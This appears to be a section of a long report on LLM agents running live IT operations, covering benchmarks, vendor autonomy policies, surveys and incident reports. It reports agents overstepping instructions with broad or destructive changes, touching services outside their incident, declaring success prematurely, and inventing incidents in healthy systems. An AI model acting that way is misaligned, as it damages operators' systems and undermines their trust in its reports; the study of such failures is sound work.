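| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | $0.81 | $2.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | $2.51 | $6.73 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | $2.30 | $6.44 |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% | $1.97 | $6.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28% | $1.14 | $4.07 |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | $6.27 | $23.84 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26% | $1.49 | $5.82 |

*Averages over all effort levels. The last column is calculated from the paper's pass rates and costs.*

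For the eight models with five reasoning effort levels, the pass rate rose only from 39.2 percent at the lowest level to 43.8 percent at the highest, while the cost per attempt rose from $1.46 to $3.38. With only 20 tasks, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 14. More reasoning does not help much if the agent still declares success as soon as the alarm stops.

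Diagnosis alone is not necessarily cheaper. In Artificial Analysis and IBM's test, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5.38 per task. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, scored ten points lower and cost 14 cents per task.

All these sums are small compared with the cost of an operator's time. At the staff cost of $150 an hour assumed in the banking example, the $5.56 for a successful repair by GPT-6 Astra would pay for a little over two minutes of work. Finding out which repairs succeeded costs more. The calculation in the table assumes that someone recognizes each failure and that the next attempt starts from a fresh copy of the broken system, as in Incident-Arena. On a live system, the next attempt has to deal with whatever the last one changed, which is closer to the continuous operation that *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests.

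## Tests of continuous operation and of unclear instructions

In benchmarks such as Incident-Arena, the agent is given a broken system, told that it is broken, and expected to repair it. An operator on duty, by contrast, has to detect faults from alerts, many of them duplicates or noise, and work out how many separate problems are behind them. A new fault may begin before anyone has fixed the last one, and a bad repair stays in the system and complicates the next repair. Much of the time nothing is wrong, and the operator should leave the system alone.

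Instructions at work are also less clear than those in benchmarks, which usually specify what the agent should achieve. For example, a colleague may ask someone to delete the old backup when there are three old backups.

### Sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon*, a benchmark from September 2026, puts an agent in charge of a live application on Kubernetes for about 90 minutes. It uses three applications, with 11, 20 and 41 services. The benchmark introduces about sixty faults during the first hour, at a rate that rises fourfold, and none in the last half hour. It removes each fault after four to twelve minutes. On average about six faults are active at once, with a peak of ten or eleven.

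The mix of faults is based on a published study of a large cloud service, where bugs in code and configuration caused 39.5 percent of severe incidents. Many of the faults therefore arrive as ordinary-looking changes that pass the usual automatic tests. In one, a new price check reads only the whole dollars in a price, so the shop rejects anything that costs less than a dollar. The agent can return to the previous release, or fix the code and release a new version.

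Every two minutes the benchmark restarts the agent, shows it all the alerts so far and gives it 110 seconds to work, but the agent can keep notes from one call to the next. It has ten tools for reading the system's state, one for filing reports and eight for making changes. The benchmark does not group the alerts, and depending on the application, 39 to 76 percent of them could belong to more than one active fault.

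The score follows each fault through three stages. Let a be 1 if the agent's reports correctly tie at least one of the fault's alerts to an incident, b be 1 if it names the right service and exactly what is wrong there, and c be 1 if it repairs the fault while the fault is still active. Each is otherwise 0. With N faults, the score is:

100 · (1 − d/2) · (1/N) · Σ (a + a·b + a·b·c) / 3

Here d is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, and this halves the score. Because the stages are multiplied, a repair counts only if the agent has grouped the alerts and located the cause. Suppose there are four faults. The agent completes all three stages for one fault, which scores 1, only groups the alerts for another, which scores a third, and misses the other two. Its total score is 100 × 1.33 / 4, or 33.3. An agent that only grouped the alerts for all four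 faults would also score 33.3.

### Results

The researchers compared ten methods. Nine used a language model, either Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows some of the methods.

| Method and model | Faults grouped | Faults located | Faults repaired | Trouble for users | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92 | 41.3 |
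| Runbook, no model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111 | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 85 | 31.3 |
| ORBIT, GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 99 | 25.9 |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 87 | 25.4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 86 | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 81 | 14.3 |

*Averages over the three applications. "Trouble for users" measures failed and slow requests, with 100 for the same run when nobody intervenes.*

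Runbook repaired the highest share of faults while they were active, at 2.4 percent, or about four out of nearly 180. It contains no language model. It looks up each alert in a fixed table and rolls back the release when errors or delays rise, adds copies when a program is unavailable, and restarts the program in most other cases. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, once with Kimi K2.5 and twice with GPT-5.6 Luna.

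Keep-agent is partly rule-based. Fixed rules group the alerts, and the model then gets one call per round to diagnose each incident and propose a repair. The researchers also tested RAG, a method with the same prompt and the same way of retrieving evidence, but which left the grouping to the model. With Kimi K2.5, RAG grouped 42.6 percent of faults and scored 23.5, while Keep-agent grouped 77.5 percent and scored 41.3. With GPT-5.6 Luna, RAG scored 8.2 and Keep-agent scored 31.3. This is probably the most useful comparison in the study, because so little else differs between the two methods. It suggests that ordinary rules should group the alerts, at least with cheap models.

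As faults accumulated, several agents wrote more reports but did little more about the faults. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, went from about 4 reports per call to 36, while its calls to read the system's state rose only from 9 to 14. ORBIT, which the researchers built for this benchmark, reached 152 reports per call with Kimi K2.5 and never changed anything. Agents that did act usually picked a service that had a fault but applied the wrong remedy. With Kimi K2.5, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions targeted faults it never repaired.

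It is hard to tell whether any of this helped users. Runbook made the most repairs, yet its users had more trouble than in the run without an agent, while Claude Code's users had less trouble although it repaired nothing. Chance may explain much of this. ORBIT took no action, so its users should have had as much trouble as in the run without an agent, but the measure of user trouble was 93 with one model and 99 with the other.

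### Two bad image tags

The paper compares two cases of the same fault, a bad image tag. The tag specifies which version of a program Kubernetes downloads, and if it is wrong, the new copies can't start. The remedy is to roll back to the previous release.

In the smallest application, the fault hit the checkout service at minute 62, while four other faults were active. Keep-agent grouped the alerts, named the service and the cause, and rolled the service back at minute 65. The service had recovered by minute 70 and was still healthy at minute 72, when the benchmark removed the fault.

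In another application, Claude Code also identified the right service. It then made two configuration changes that did not help, and the benchmark's safety layer rejected its third attempt. It began the rollback at minute 52, but the benchmark removed the fault at minute 54, before the repair had taken effect, so Claude Code got no credit.

Claude Code wasted time on a fairly ordinary fault, but the successful case also shows how little time there was. The rollback took up to five minutes to work, and most methods that grouped many faults needed about three minutes to report one. Together, these delays could take about eight minutes, even if the diagnosis were instant and correct. If the faults' lifetimes were spread evenly between four and twelve minutes, which the paper does not state, half of the faults would have ended by then. Some repairs, such as a restart, work faster. Still, the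 2.4 percent partly reflects how briefly the benchmark's faults lasted, and not only the agents' ability.

### What the strongest models might do

The researchers acknowledge that neither model is the most capable available. They chose cheap ones because operators deal with large numbers of alerts, and kept the cost of each run below $8. The choice of model affected results in SREGym's single-fault tests, where the agent Stratus repaired nearly twice as many problems with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as with Kimi K2.5. The entries for Claude Code and Codex are also easy to misread, because both programs ran on one of the two cheap models without access to a command line.

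*SRE-Marathon* therefore can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could keep up with sixty faults. They would probably diagnose more of them, but a limit of 110 seconds would put a model that reasons for longer at a disadvantage. In Incident-Arena, about half of the agents needed more than three minutes to take their first correct action. Cost would be another obstacle. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.28 per attempt in Incident-Arena, so sixty separate attempts would cost nearly $200 for 90 minutes of operation.

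The fault rate is also far from normal, because the researchers chose it to stress the agents rather than to imitate a typical hour. They therefore also ran ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on shorter schedules in which each fault stayed active until the end.

| Faults in the run | Faults repaired | Faults taken through all three stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
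| About 60 | 0.6% | 0% | 25.4 |

The same agent and model repaired half the faults when there were five, so poor repair skill can't fully explain the collapse. But the short runs differ from the long ones in several ways, including how long each fault lasted and how often the benchmark called the agent, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the collapse came from the number of faults and how much from the time limit.

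A diagnosis earns credit only if it matches a name on a fixed list, so an agent that describes the right cause in other words gets no credit. This may favour methods that report in a set vocabulary, as Runbook does. Results also depend on the schedule of faults. ReAct scored 20.1, 17.0 and 7.3 on three schedules for the same application, so small differences in the main table mean little.

Ninety minutes is also short for continuous operation. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents that act intermittently over weeks of recorded events. In one task, an agent watches a prediction market and the news for four weeks and has to raise an alert before the price moves. The same model's results could vary widely between runs, but they became steadier with a suitable mechanism for deciding when to wake the agent. Although the task involves prediction markets rather than servers, this suggests that waking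 an agent at fixed intervals may not be best for server operations either.

### Finding a fault in a healthy system

An agent that monitors a system all day will mostly see it working normally. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study of its own diagnostic product, asked agents for the root cause of an incident when no incident was occurring. Codex found errors in a checkout service's logs and attributed them to another program's restart 74 minutes earlier. The restart had happened, but it was no longer causing problems.

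Causely's product can report that there is no active root cause. When the agents could query it, HolmesGPT running on a Claude Sonnet model stopped inventing incidents, but Codex still invented them 33 percent of the time. Causely has an obvious interest in this result. Asking for the cause of an incident also implies that there is one, so an agent asked to check whether anything was wrong might do better.

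But even a low rate of false alarms would matter. An agent called every two minutes runs 720 times a day. If it invented an incident in 1 percent of those calls, operators would have to rule out about seven a day. If the agent could act alone, it would make about seven unnecessary repairs a day instead.

Old or permanent noise can also hide a real fault. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of why agents reach wrong diagnoses, describes a disk fault on a storage machine that showed up only as slow responses elsewhere. The agent blamed an advertising service that always produces a lot of errors, and never checked the underlying machines. Clark and colleagues saw agents blame a crash on a low memory limit, even though the agents had also seen evidence of the real cause, an invalid database password. An experienced operator learns which services always produce errors, but an agent that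 starts afresh every two minutes needs a written note of this, which it must read and trust.

### Which old branch?

People also leave things out when they give instructions. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when this happens. They built 69 routine tasks, such as deleting a stale branch (a separate line of work on a program's code), rolling back a test release or silencing a known alert. They based each task on a documented incident, a security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

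For each task they wrote 32 versions of the instruction and kept everything else the same. The versions differed in three respects:

- how clearly the instruction stated the action, at four levels;
- how precisely it identified the object, at four levels, from a full and unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects;
- whether a mistake would stay within a contained system or spread through a shared one, at two levels.

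This gave 2,208 instructions. The agents could act without asking for approval. Afterwards, software compared the system with its earlier state. A run was a safe success if the agent changed the intended object and nothing else. It was an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object, or did something broader or more destructive than the task required.

| Agent and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked a question | Oversteps as a share of runs with an action |
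|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 56% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 68% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 56% |

*The last column is calculated from the two before the questions. The others are shares of all runs.*

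The paper's abstract states that 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs crossed a boundary, but those figures cover only the runs in which the agent acted. Of all runs, including those in which the agent asked a question or stopped, 27.0 to 46.3 percent crossed one. That is still a lot for routine work, though the models were small or already fairly old when the paper appeared in July 2026. Stronger models might guess better or ask more often.

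Vague descriptions of the object hurt performance the most. When the instruction gave the object's full name, 67.9 percent of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes, compared with only 8.6 percent at the vaguest level. The low figure is partly due to the test's design, because several objects fit the vague description and only one counts as correct. How often the agents acted at all is a better sign of recklessness, and that fell only from 70.9 to 59.5 percent.

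Vagueness isn't the only cause. Even when the instruction gave the object's full name, the agent went too far in about a third of the runs in which it acted, usually by doing something broader than necessary. Some of these instructions were still unclear about the action.

More surprisingly, agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent). A careful person who wasn't sure which database to delete would hesitate much longer over one that customers use.

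The results were worst for the work closest to an operator's. Agents did something too broad in 59.8 percent of runs on tasks that controlled deployments and traffic, and in 77.2 percent on tasks that controlled infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. The rate was between 14.4 and 37.6 percent for all other kinds of task. Deleting a branch affects one branch, but a change to a shared routing or alert setting can affect every service that uses it. (The 77.2 percent is less certain, because the paper lists seven infrastructure tasks in one place and counts three in another.)

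*SRE-Marathon* found a milder version of the same problem. No agent attempted a forbidden operation, but 22 percent of ReAct's actions with Kimi K2.5, and 35 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna, affected services outside the incident it was meant to handle.

### Does it help to let agents ask?

Ji and colleagues recommend giving agents an explicit way to ask the user a question. They point out that Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs inside OpenAI's Codex program but only 10.5 percent inside OpenCode, and suggest that Codex makes asking easier.

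Their own figures are less encouraging. Oversteps stayed at about 32 percent in both programs, despite the extra questions. Safe successes fell from 25.3 to 15.5 percent, and the agent stopped without asking anything in fewer runs. The two programs differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that asking is useless. But an agent can ask many questions and still fail to ask when it is about to make a mistake.

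The agents asked more often as the object became vaguer, which makes sense because a question like "which of these three branches?" is easy to ask. Vague wording about the action had a less consistent effect. Claude Code asked in 63.1 percent of runs at the third of four levels of vagueness but in 49.6 percent at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues think a very vague request leaves the agent with nothing specific to ask about, so it guesses or gives up. Higher stakes again made little difference.

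Whether an agent should guess or ask depends partly on the stakes. In an invented example, an agent is 90 percent sure which object the user means, and asking would take five minutes of the user's time. If a wrong guess would take ten minutes to fix, guessing loses one minute on average, so the agent should guess. If a wrong guess would take 50 hours to fix, guessing loses five hours on average, so the agent should ask. The agent is equally sure in both cases, so a rule based only on its confidence would give the wrong answer in one of them.

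In 2003, Boutilier and colleagues proposed a similar method for dividing servers among applications, but tested it only in preliminary experiments. If the arbiter's choice could fall too far short of the best one, the arbiter would request more utility values before deciding. It calculated the possible shortfall from upper and lower limits on the value of every choice. The scheme assumed that the software receiving these requests would always answer. An LLM agent has no such limits, and the person who could answer its questions may be unavailable.

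### The old difficulty of saying what one wants

Autonomic computing researchers had the same difficulty getting goals from people. Kephart wrote in 2005 that people find utility functions "difficult and awkward to specify" and that the functions would not be truly useful until there were better ways to elicit preferences. The 2011 keynote on IBM's first decade of autonomic computing still listed this as work to do. Outside IBM, Garcia Paucar and Bencomo wrote in *A Survey on Preferences of Quality Attributes in the Decision-making* that identifying preferences correctly is a major difficulty for self-adaptive systems, and that preferences people set while designing a system may not suit the conditions it later meets.

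LLM agents make instructions much easier to give, but people still leave out information. An agent would probably infer that one overheated sensor is better than ten, a preference that the simple formula in IBM's cooling example failed to express. But it can't infer from its training which of three old backups a particular company still needs, so it has to check the company's records or ask a person.

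The two kinds of system also fail differently when information is missing. IBM's arbiter could not divide the servers without values to compare, so people had to supply numbers, though the numbers could be bad. An instruction in ordinary English can leave out the object's name and still look complete, and the agent can supply one without anyone noticing. IBM's method made goals tedious to specify, but it revealed some of the missing information before the software acted.

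Continuous operation makes this worse, because an instruction can become unclear after it is written. "Delete the old backup every Friday" is clear while there is only one old backup. If a colleague makes another on Thursday, the instruction could refer to either one, and the person who wrote it may not know that anything has changed.

Ji and colleagues therefore also propose limits outside the model. The operating system could intercept destructive commands and either block them or require confirmation, regardless of the agent's goal. This would prevent some of the worst mistakes, but someone still has to decide which commands to block. Banning all database deletions is easy, but blocking only the mistaken ones requires a list of the databases that may be deleted. Their simplest advice for users is to name the exact object, which works only if the user knows that there is more than one.

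## Company reports and surveys: how much autonomy operators give agents

Companies differ in which commands they let agents execute on live systems without asking. Google lets its main operations agent handle minor incidents alone. Amazon Web Services (AWS) requires a person to approve every change its agent makes in a customer's account. Microsoft lets customers choose, but its default settings conflict with its own advice.

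All three companies have an interest in making their agents look good. Their technical documentation is still fairly reliable on what the agents are allowed to do, because customers use it to set access rights. Their figures on how well the agents work need more caution.

### Google's AI Operator

Google's most detailed account comes from four of its engineers. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe an agent called AI Operator that responds first when an alert fires. It works like this:

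1. AI Operator reads the alert and runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how Google's engineers handled similar incidents.
2. It settles on a cause and picks a mitigation, such as sending traffic away from a group of machines. A mitigation stops the harm to users but may leave the underlying defect in place.
3. It passes the request to a separate program, Actus, which turns it into an exact plan and tries a dry run. Actus also checks that the action targets an open incident and doesn't clash with another action in progress.
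4. For critical operations, an engineer has to approve the plan. In minor incidents Actus carries it out without approval, unless it detects a raised risk, in which case it asks an engineer after all.
5. AI Operator waits for a set period. If the alert has cleared, it stops. If not, it investigates again.

If AI Operator can't find the cause, or the problem falls outside its limits, it hands the problem to an engineer with a record of its investigation. Engineers can also press a "Red Button" that pauses every agent's actions at once.

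Actus's checks set limits outside the model, as Ji and colleagues recommended after testing unclear instructions. The check for clashing actions also handles a simple form of an old problem, in which managers interfere with each other. The last step is weaker, because many agents in Incident-Arena declared success when the system only looked healthy. That mistake matters less for a mitigation than for a repair, but somebody still has to find the defect after a mitigation.

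Google has a test for when to give software more autonomy, which IBM's papers lacked. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, software suggests which action mitigated it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. The confirmed answers become "golden" data. An agent's proposal counts as correct only if it matches the golden answer exactly, including the program and version to roll back. An agent may act alone in a particular kind of situation only after it has achieved a sustained and statistically significant success rate on this data.

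The test is strict because it requires an exact match, so a different action that would also have worked counts as a failure. But if a tired engineer accepts a wrong suggestion, the error enters the data, and the agent then gets credit for repeating it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents. They don't publish the success rate it had to reach, the rate it achieved, or how many of those incidents it handled alone.

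### Who takes over when the agent gives up?

In the most contentious passage of Google's account, Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that as AI takes over low-level mitigation, trying to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". Their main reason is that they don't expect people working as before to keep up with the volume of code changes, since organizations are aiming for up to four times as many with AI. They argue that engineers should instead design the agents' limits, curate the test data and oversee the agents' behaviour.

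Google's design seems to fit Bainbridge's warning closely, since it leaves people with the hardest tasks and less practice at them. Engineers get only the incidents that AI Operator couldn't explain or wasn't allowed to touch. The Red Button is meant for catastrophic, complex outages, and after someone presses it, people have to do the agents' work while the outage is still going on.

Google's own rules also assume that people can take over. *AI in SRE*, a shorter post by Malesevic and Heiser with the same main title, requires each agent to have a well-defined backup, automated or manual, and a manual backup is only useful if someone can still carry it out. The post also calls for business continuity plans to cover failures of the AI.

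Google is right that nobody should restart thousands of programs by hand just to stay in practice. Engineers handed much of that routine work to conventional automation long before LLM agents, and Malesevic and Heiser see no need to replace automation that already works. But diagnosing an unfamiliar failure depends on knowing how the system reacts when someone changes it, and engineers learn much of that from ordinary incidents. AI Operator's notes help the engineer understand the system's current state sooner, but they are the agent's interpretation and can mislead an expert, as George's telephone reports did.

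A possible compromise would be to have engineers handle a random sample of the minor incidents without the agent. This would preserve some of their skill and give Google a comparison group for measuring what the agent contributes.

### AWS asks every time

AWS sells an agent that investigates incidents in customers' systems. It launched as AWS DevOps Agent and is now called AWS Ops Agent. In its March 2026 launch post, AWS described a new class of agents that "run persistently without constant human oversight". This was true of investigations, but at that stage the agent could make almost no changes.

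The AWS documentation shows how the agent's permitted scope grew over the following months. In December 2025, AWS told customers to give the agent read-only permissions. In a June 2026 copy of the security page, AWS still said that the agent's tools could not alter resources, except to open tickets and support cases. AWS described this limit as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a log file.

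The agent gained "directed actions" on 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new*. These let it change systems when an operator asks, but actions that create or modify anything are off by default. AWS's *Document history* shows that documentation was added on 2 December for plans that the agent runs one stage at a time. An operator can stop these plans or roll them back. On the current product page, AWS says the agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps to undo it, and promises that "nothing runs until you approve".

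Takayama, an outside engineer, tried the feature within days of its release and described the results in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (2026). He deliberately broke a demonstration system in two ways. First, he deleted a firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and drew up a plan to restore the rule, but AWS's software blocked the plan because the operation wasn't on its list of supported actions. In the second test, he removed a network route. The agent asked for approval, and after Takayama gave it, the route was restored and the application worked again.

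The test covers only two staged faults, but it shows how several limits work together. The customer sets the agent's maximum permissions. After each approval, the agent gets temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and its target. According to AWS's guide, which Takayama quotes, the agent refuses some operations, including deleting databases and loosening the controls on its own permissions, even if the customer has allowed them and an operator approves.

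This is a sensible precaution against the overly broad actions that Ji and colleagues saw in their tests. An agent whose credentials permit one new network route can't reorganize the network. It could still add the wrong route, and the main protection against that is the operator's judgment.

Customers can build more autonomy around the product than AWS builds into it. In one example AWS published, the agent's plan goes automatically to a second agent, which edits the program's code and submits the change for review. A person only has to approve that change before the fix goes live. In separate guidance on approvals, AWS warns against granting standing permission for all future operations of one type, because this would "effectively remove human oversight" from them.

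### Azure SRE Agent and its defaults

In July 2025, Microsoft documented three modes for its equivalent, Azure SRE Agent, starting with read-only, and required approval for any action the agent took on a user's behalf. That October, it promised that by default the agent would never change Azure resources without explicit human approval.

By June 2026 Microsoft's defaults were more complicated. A new agent starts in Review mode, where it proposes a change and an administrator approves or denies it. For example, it might propose restarting a slow production application and warn that the application could be down for 30 to 60 seconds. In Autonomous mode, it would restart the application and report afterwards. The Review default applies only where no more specific setting exists, and response plans, which customers write to tell the agent how to handle a type of incident, default to Autonomous.

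On the same page, Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts. A customer who writes a response plan for a production system and keeps the default setting therefore gets the opposite of what Microsoft advises. IBM's experience with DB2 suggests that many customers will keep the default. Even in Autonomous mode, the agent has to ask a person if it lacks permission to reach a resource. But Microsoft says elsewhere that the agent can run any command that the standard Azure command-line tool can, whereas AWS keeps a list of supported actions.

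In Review mode, the approval buttons appear only for changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send an e-mail or post a message to colleagues without approval unless the customer adds other controls.

Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then switch the patterns they consistently approve to Autonomous. For frequent, harmless tasks this is reasonable. For rarer incidents it provides very little evidence. Suppose an alert fires three times a week and an operator approves the agent's proposal all 12 times in four weeks. Even if every approved action worked, an agent that fails 22 percent of the time would still produce 12 successes in a row about one time in 20:

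0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

Approval is also weaker evidence than success, because the operator may have approved an action that did nothing useful while the problem went away by itself.

### Reported gains in speed

The companies also publish figures on how much time their agents save. The table lists the clearest ones from Google's paper, AWS's launch post and the customer cases AWS selected for its website.

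| Tool | Reported gain | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Google's suggested cause, shown to the engineer | 10% less time to mitigate | A/B test |
| Google's investigation dashboards | About 44% less time to mitigate | Method not given; supported incidents only |
| AWS agent at Amazon Ads | 33% less time to resolve | Internal data from nine teams, April and May 2026 |
| AWS agent at Applied Data Finance, a lender | 64% less time to recover | Customer's average before and after, 9.07 and 3.25 hours |
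| AWS agent at Habby, a games publisher | 80% less time to resolve | Customer's statement, from about two hours to 20 minutes |
| AWS agent at Western Governors University | 77% less time to resolve | One incident, 28 minutes against an estimated two hours |

The smallest figure is the only one from a controlled experiment. This doesn't prove that the others are exaggerated, because the tools differ, and the one tested offers only modest help by showing an engineer one suggested cause. But an A/B test compares similar incidents with and without the tool over the same period. A before-and-after comparison can also reflect new staff, better monitoring or easier incidents, and a comparison with an estimate depends on the judgment of whoever made it.

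Some of AWS's other cases include no production results. Commonwealth Bank of Australia recreated a difficult network problem as a test, and the agent found the cause in under 15 minutes. The trading platform Dhan describes only the results it expects. At launch, AWS's headline claim was that the agent cut the time to resolve incidents by "up to 75%", based on reports from customers and partners who had used the preview. That figure is a maximum, so the typical gain was smaller.

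The Amazon Ads case is the most informative, although Amazon owns both the agent and the business using it. Investigation time fell by 58 percent, but total resolution time fell by only 33 percent. If the whole saving came from investigation and both averages cover the same incidents, investigation must have taken about 57 percent of the original time (0.33/0.58). An agent that only investigates would then leave the other 43 percent unchanged, even if its diagnosis were instant and perfect. This is probably the best practical argument for letting agents act, and the Amazon Ads team has begun to experiment with other agents that use the diagnosis to ship fixes autonomously.

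Microsoft's figures describe scale more than speed, and they are hard to reconcile. In November 2025, *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (vyomnagrani, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, put the total saved across the company's product teams at over 20,000 engineering hours. When the product launched in March 2026, Microsoft claimed that much every month, along with more than 35,000 incidents mitigated. A Microsoft page from about the same time describes the 35,000 incidents as "handled autonomously" and gives savings of 50,000 hours over nine months. The monthly figure can be right only if most of those savings came at the end of the nine months.

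In August, Microsoft (2026) announced that the agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services, "with up to 50% resolved autonomously". Half of 1.5 million is 750,000, more than 20 times the figure from the spring. Use may have grown that fast, or Microsoft may have begun counting smaller events as incidents. Closed false alarms could also count as resolved incidents. The numbers suggest that the agent acts without people on a large scale inside Microsoft, but they don't measure how difficult or risky those actions were.

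### What managers report

Surveys cover more companies but in less detail. Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) is based on a survey of 919 senior leaders at companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. All of them were directly involved in or responsible for developing or introducing AI agents, so the sample excludes companies that had decided against agents. The research firm Y2 ran the survey in November and December 2025. Dynatrace paid for it, sells monitoring software, and recommends better monitoring as the way to more autonomy.

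About 70 percent of respondents used agents in IT operations. Most respondents (64 percent) were building both autonomous and supervised agents, while 23 percent were building only supervised ones and 13 percent only autonomous ones.

The survey report is inconsistent about how often people check agents' decisions. It gives 69 percent as the share of decisions that a person verifies, but elsewhere it gives "more than two-thirds" as the share of respondents whose companies have people verify them. When asked how they validate agents, only 47 percent of respondents chose human review of the output. It is safest to conclude only that human checking was common. Senior leaders may also not know how carefully their staff check.

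Respondents most often cited security, privacy and compliance as barriers to putting agents into production (52 percent), followed by technical difficulty managing and monitoring agents (51 percent). The most common technical problem was a limited ability to set clear rules for when an agent should act alone and when it should ask (45 percent), and 41 percent cited limited visibility into how agents make or carry out decisions. IBM's autonomic computing customers had a similar difficulty with rules, because they had to write them for decisions they would normally leave to judgment.

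Respondents expected about half of future IT work to involve people, and about 60 percent of future work in business functions. These forecasts come from managers who have to justify their budgets, but even they were not planning to remove people from operations.

### IBM's levels, 23 years later

The sequence in which companies now extend an agent's autonomy closely resembles the maturity levels Ganek and Corbi published for IBM in 2003.

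| What the software does | IBM's level | Google's level | Azure SRE Agent | AWS Ops Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers information | 2 | L0 | ReadOnly | From launch |
| Recommends an action | 3 | L1 | ReadOnly | From launch |
| Acts after approval | 3 | L2 | Review | Since August 2026 |
| Acts alone within limits | 4 | L3 | Autonomous | Not for changes |
| Handles complex incidents from start to finish alone | 4 | L4 | No separate mode | Not for changes |
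| Translates business goals into settings everywhere | 5 | None | None | None |

*The match is approximate, because each company draws the lines differently.*

Google's scale stops short of IBM's level 5. At its highest level, L4, an agent can manage a complicated incident and change its approach when a first attempt fails. A company could reach L4 and still have people decide how fast the website should be, how much to spend on servers and which service gets priority when there isn't enough capacity.

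The modern scales also apply to one type of action at a time, whereas IBM's scheme gave a customer's whole operation a single level. AI Operator, for example, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. This improves on IBM's scheme because a company can hand over easily reversed actions, as cloud platforms did years ago, without waiting until it trusts the software with everything.

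### Moving on or settling at approval?

On paper, agents' permitted scope has widened. Within about a year, AWS went from giving agents read-only access to letting them make approved changes, and Microsoft went from requiring approval by default to response plans that act without approval by default. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe L2 as either a short-lived stage for building trust or the state an agent falls back to when a safety check fails. They also give a financial reason to move beyond L2, which is to hold the cost of operations steady while the amount of new code quadruples.

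However, all three companies still use or recommend human approval for important production systems. They might keep it even if agents become much more reliable, partly because it leaves a person to hold accountable. AWS, for example, records who approved each action. Approval also takes little of engineers' time when serious incidents are rare. An engineer already awake for a major outage loses little by reading one more proposal, unless the outage is growing by the second.

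Operators will most likely divide actions by risk, letting agents handle frequent, minor and reversible problems alone and requiring them to ask about the rest. Many organizations would then move further along the sequence for some actions and stop at approval for others.

The totals that companies publish don't show whether agents have gained autonomy over the same work or the mix of work has changed. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 changes to production systems in January, all with approval. In June it makes another 100 approved production changes and also restarts test servers 300 times without needing approval. The share of autonomous actions has risen from zero to 75 percent, but every production change still needs approval.

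To show that operators are giving agents more autonomy, a company would have to track the same type of action on the same type of system. It could report what share of those actions ran without approval each month, how often they failed, and how often the company restored the approval step after a failure. If the share of production rollbacks needing approval fell from 100 percent to 20 percent over a year, with no more failures than before, operators would clearly be letting the agent do more on its own. If that share stayed at 100 percent for two years while the agent's proposals were nearly always right, operators would have settled on keeping the approval step.

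The approvals also need checking. If an operator approves 500 proposals in a row, each within three seconds, the agent is effectively acting alone. A company could measure how long people take to decide and how many proposals they reject, or insert a few harmless but wrong proposals to see whether anyone notices. Much of the data already exists, since Google stores a full record of every AI Operator run and AWS's customers have a log of every approval.

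## Incident reports: how older automation and LLM agents fail

Companies seldom publish such logs, so outsiders learn how automation fails mainly from incident reports, which companies, customers and journalists write after something goes badly wrong. The best reports give the order of events in enough detail to compare a conventional control loop with an LLM agent.

### Two Enactors and an old plan

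AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* covers the outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 in Northern Virginia. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it by name through DNS, and AWS has to update the DNS records as machines fail and new ones come into use. A program called the Planner periodically writes a new plan for the records, and three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans. The copies run independently in different locations so that the others can carry on if one fails.

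That night, two Enactors got in each other's way. The plan numbers here are invented, but the order of events is AWS's.

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100 and checks that it is newer than the plan in use, which it is.
2. A runs into unusual delays and keeps retrying. Meanwhile, the Planner writes dozens of newer plans.
3. Enactor B picks up plan 140, applies it everywhere within a short time, and starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
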